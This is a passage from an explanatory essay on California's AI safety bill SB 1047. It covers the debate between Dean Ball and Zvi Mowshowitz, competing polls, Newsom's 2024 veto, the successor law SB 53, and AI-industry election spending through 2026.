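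Ball won at least one point. Mowshowitz had denied that the bill imposed precautions before training, and Ball quoted the clause that required them of any developer who could not already declare its model safe. They also disagreed about open-source AI. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill banned no existing open-weight model and that only companies like Meta and Mistral might have to worry in the future. Ball replied that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old, probably with fewer than 50 employees, and hoped that many more small companies would reach that level. But Ball also admitted that it had been unclear to write that the bill could outlaw new open-source models, and that the claim should have been about new *foundation* models, the large ones that other developers build on.

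Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz fit the usual picture of his side. Ball favored reporting requirements for the most advanced models and safety standards for AI in particular industries. Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that he was "generally against California trying to act like it is the federal government". Wiener later dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. Ball had criticized both, but so had many others, so his own influence is impossible to isolate.

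Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI organizations Answer.AI and fast.ai, thought the bill was flawed but fixable. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes his warning about "undue burdens on AI development" in a list of critics. The list also includes the California Chamber of Commerce, which by late August opposed the bill in any form. Lists like this make people with conditional objections look like outright opponents. Some people changed their minds, including the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, who first opposed the bill but later thought it would do almost nothing and might prevent something worse.

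Elon Musk was the best-known person to take a qualified position. On August 26, he posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill, citing his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the law would likely affect Musk's own company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Some opponents on X still assumed that he wanted to hurt competitors. Musk can't have influenced the wording, because the last amended text had appeared four days before his post. The post may have helped the bill with legislators or with Newsom, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

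### What the public thought

Both sides commissioned polls and got very different answers. AIPI ran several. After critics complained about the wording of earlier polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions for one of them with Ball.

| Dates (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
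| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with questions written jointly with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The second and third polls were only five days apart, so a real change of opinion probably doesn't explain the gap. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the questions from the Chamber's poll. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" could face eight-figure fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The description gave no argument for the bill and left out catastrophes, safety testing and the $100 million threshold. Surprisingly, 28 percent still supported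 the bill after reading this one-sided description.

The new agency was in the bill when the Chamber's pollster asked about it, but Wiener removed it days later. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber was still promoting the poll just before the final floor votes.

Supporters also asked leading questions. Economic Security Project Action, the parent organization of one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,136 registered voters nationwide. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that respondents read about AI shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, and about companies having to add "reasonable safeguards". The question included no opposing argument. Eighty percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, according to the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which also cites an earlier David Binder Research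 poll that found 77 percent support in California. The Center for AI Safety commissioned that earlier poll, which described the bill similarly.

AIPI's July question was fairer because it gave arguments from both sides, but small changes to the question still affected the answers. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59 percent supported the legislation when first asked, but only 47 percent of the same people wanted their representatives to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22 to 38 percent.

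The jointly worded poll is the best of these. Its main question covered safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports majorities in favor among Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent). The lead shrank to 48–33 when the pollster named prominent people and groups on each side, including Musk and Hinton for the bill and Pelosi against it.

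The wording of the question also changed whether respondents preferred federal or state regulation of AI. The Chamber's question was only whether federal or state policy was best, and respondents preferred federal policy by 51 to 25 percent. The joint poll's question was what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead, while 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

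Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster told them. In the Chamber's poll, 87 percent had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, but the question was about AI in general. In AIPI's July survey, about a third had no opinion on the Frontier Model Division even after reading what it would do. People who followed the debate were often confused too. Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that no agency could lower the $100 million threshold.

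Even so, the joint poll suggests that the public was less divided than the people arguing on X and did not broadly oppose the bill. The tech industry may also have been divided. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that tech workers in the July sample favored the bill by 64 to 17 percent, though the margin of error for this group is larger because they were only part of the 1,000-person sample.

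Support was also nearly the same before and after the August amendments, at 65 percent in AIPI's early August poll and 62 percent in the joint one. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but most voters seem to have been judging the general idea of safety rules for powerful AI, which the amendments left in place.

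## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what followed?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but overrides are rare, and the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 of 80 votes, six short of that threshold. Newsom's stated reasons differed from those most opponents had given.

### The veto message

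In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, whereas OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by cost and computation. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the public would then have "a false sense of security" about the state's control over AI. He also complained that the bill imposed the same duties whether or not a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought this applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions"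 of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how quickly they were changing, and cited the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing and the risk analyses that California agencies were carrying out.

The bill's supporters did not believe the argument about small models. The blog Astral Codex Ten said that "zero" people wanted the bill rejected for sparing small models. Opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, and supporters had gladly given them. Mowshowitz also refused to believe that Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough.

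This is a strong reason to doubt Newsom's sincerity, but it doesn't show that small models are safe. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. (The example comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of Wiener's next AI bill.) A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered a system like that. But that gap is a reason to pass a second law for specialized models, and the veto left both large and specialized models unregulated. Newsom offered no evidence that SB 1047 would have made anyone complacent.

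Newsom's case for regulating uses was better. The same model can write party invitations for one customer and help another decide who gets a loan. Most of the risk comes from the setting, which the company deploying the model knows much better than the developer. Agencies that oversee lending or medicine already have standards to apply, whereas nobody in 2024 had settled tests for whether a model could help cause mass deaths. A rule on uses also applies to models of any size, so it avoids the gap he complained about.

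Astral Codex Ten answered with the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism. Al-Qaeda would ignore a rule on how models may be used. This is a good answer for the catastrophes SB 1047 dealt with, though a poor one for careless lending decisions, which the bill did not address.

### Who influenced the decision?

Newsom had also hinted at his thinking that month when he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and a close friend, that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose "that competitiveness". The remark appears in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news story that the blog meetrajeshwar reposted without a byline, apparently from Politico. In the veto message, Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had made a similar argument when he rejected limits on self-driving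 trucks.

The public pressure on Newsom is well documented. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him and personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, published a statement against it. On September 12, the National Venture Capital Association asked for a veto in a letter and warned that investment would move to other tech hubs (NVCA 2024). Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), though that sum also covered dozens of other policies.

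Much less is certain about the private appeals. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill, according to the meetrajeshwar repost. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied" against it. The blog added that Newsom owed Conway favors because Conway had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* claimed that Conway had seemingly threatened Wiener's career. It also named Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist for a16z. The reposted story supports this in general terms, since it describes opponents hiring lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom. None of these accounts describes what anybody told Newsom in private.

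Explanations based on ambition are even harder to check. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought a governor considering a run for president would be afraid to anger tech donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, pointed to the state budget, which depends heavily on income tax from the tech industry. Many people also suspected Pelosi of trying to weaken Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it. A Guardian opinion article called Pelosi's statement the probable "death knell" for the bill, but the article was guessing at what Newsom thought.

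The public record is probably enough to explain the veto. Newsom had warned against overregulation for years, and both the industry and the most powerful Democrat from his home city opposed the bill. The reposted story called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. Conway's lobbying may have helped, but there is no good evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

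There is also no direct evidence that posts on X influenced him. He cited none, and his veto message repeats none of the popular claims about prison, kill switches or a ban on open-source AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported his remark that the bill had "created its own weather system", and X was certainly part of that. But he also told the newspaper that such a decision depended on "who the last person on the call was", which sounds more like private persuasion. X could have affected him indirectly through Pelosi, who had cited Fei-Fei Li's version of the shutdown claim, but Li's article could have reached Pelosi without X.

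### Reactions to the veto

Pelosi praised Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto. Conway, Garry Tan and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman also thanked or praised him. In a statement, the California Chamber of Commerce also expressed gratitude and asked that future rules follow national standards.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations", but told a reporter it would be a win in the long run if it led to actual policy. Others were angrier, including the socialist magazine Jacobin, whose article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on an industry pressure campaign.

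Some supporters began discussing a broader and harsher bill. Rob Wiblin, a host of the EA-aligned podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked on X whether people worried about AI catastrophes should join "a popular front" for a bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Astral Codex Ten described a common warning from supporters that SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get and that "anti-tech socialists" would write the next one.

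Dean Ball asked them not to do this. He called the AI safety movement a "long-term friend" of people who wanted technological progress, and feared that it would become just another left-wing cause. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and looking for agreement on each. The people who had welcomed the veto disagreed about what should replace the bill. Ball dreaded "use-based" regulation, which was roughly what Newsom and Andrew Ng wanted.

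Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had campaigned against the bill, later questioned his own role. At a conference in December 2024, he said that a venture capitalist was biased and should not lead the discussion, but "in that case I was actually driving the conversation". He hoped academics and technologists would take over, according to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). He still opposed the bill, calling it the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals then before American lawmakers. He was openly acknowledging how much an investor had shaped the argument, but his remark is not evidence of what persuaded Newsom.

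### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts who would help the state write better rules, with Li among its leaders. Teri Olle, whose organization had sponsored SB 1047, found it "ironic" to give the job to outspoken opponents of the bill. Li replied that it would be just as ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI.

Olle's fears proved mostly wrong. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener cited it as showing growing evidence of severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. He then used its recommendations in SB 53, and Olle's organization was again among the sponsors. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

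SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says its core is a published framework that explains how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the law omits earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and outside audits. The incident deadlines in the table come from Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

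| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety protocol | Publish a safety framework, plus a report before releasing each new frontier model |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; main fines only after harm or an imminent threat | No such duty; fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework, even without harm |
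| Audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risks |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in almost every respect, but it lets the attorney general fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework even if no one has been hurt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training.

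The law also closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it selects models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and also doesn't distinguish high-risk uses from ordinary ones, so those two objections probably did not decide the 2024 veto. His demand for evidence is more believable, since he had the working group's report by the time he signed SB 53. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which partly meets his concern about adaptability. But SB 53 also dropped the duties that would have cost the industry most, and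 nobody can tell from the two bills which change mattered more to him.

Opposition to SB 53 was milder. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, but the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said in July that they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), another story on the meetrajeshwar blog. New supporters, including Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action, broadened the coalition somewhat, though the bill was much less strict than the one supporters had threatened.

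Andreessen Horowitz hardly changed its argument. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" and could lead to 50 different sets of state rules, Fortune (2025) reported. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the law a step forward but wanted stronger risk thresholds and rigorous outside evaluations.

### New laws and election money

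New York Governor Kathy Hochul followed California in December 2025 by signing the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. That same month, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal state laws by itself, and California kept legislating.

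On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations that can assess AI models. Using them is voluntary. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents the law as one of the working group's main recommendations in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. California has thus returned to an optional scheme, much like the one in the first drafts of SB 1047.

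By then both sides were also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Casado's firm, a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors.

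The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats this election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

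Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, noted that Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation as long as Congress took the lead. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation.

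Neither network did well in November's closest races. Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive race was on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) recorded in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First could claim a Democratic win in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. But several candidates it had supported in Republican primaries struggled or lost in the general election. Most of the industry's money had gone to primaries and safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections.

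Wiener won Pelosi's seat, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Public First's nonprofit had reportedly put another $3 million behind him in October (Zhou, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, 2026).

The core of the 2024 camps had therefore survived, with a16z and OpenAI's president on one side and Anthropic and the safety groups on the other. Both camps were now much better funded and more organized. But some people's alliances had changed. Elon Musk, who had backed SB 1047, was now close to Trump's movement, which preferred less regulation. Garry Tan, who had mocked the bill's supporters in 2024, helped fund a super PAC for Wiener. The Intercept (2026) connected Tan's support to a different issue, Wiener's opposition to two proposed wealth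 taxes.
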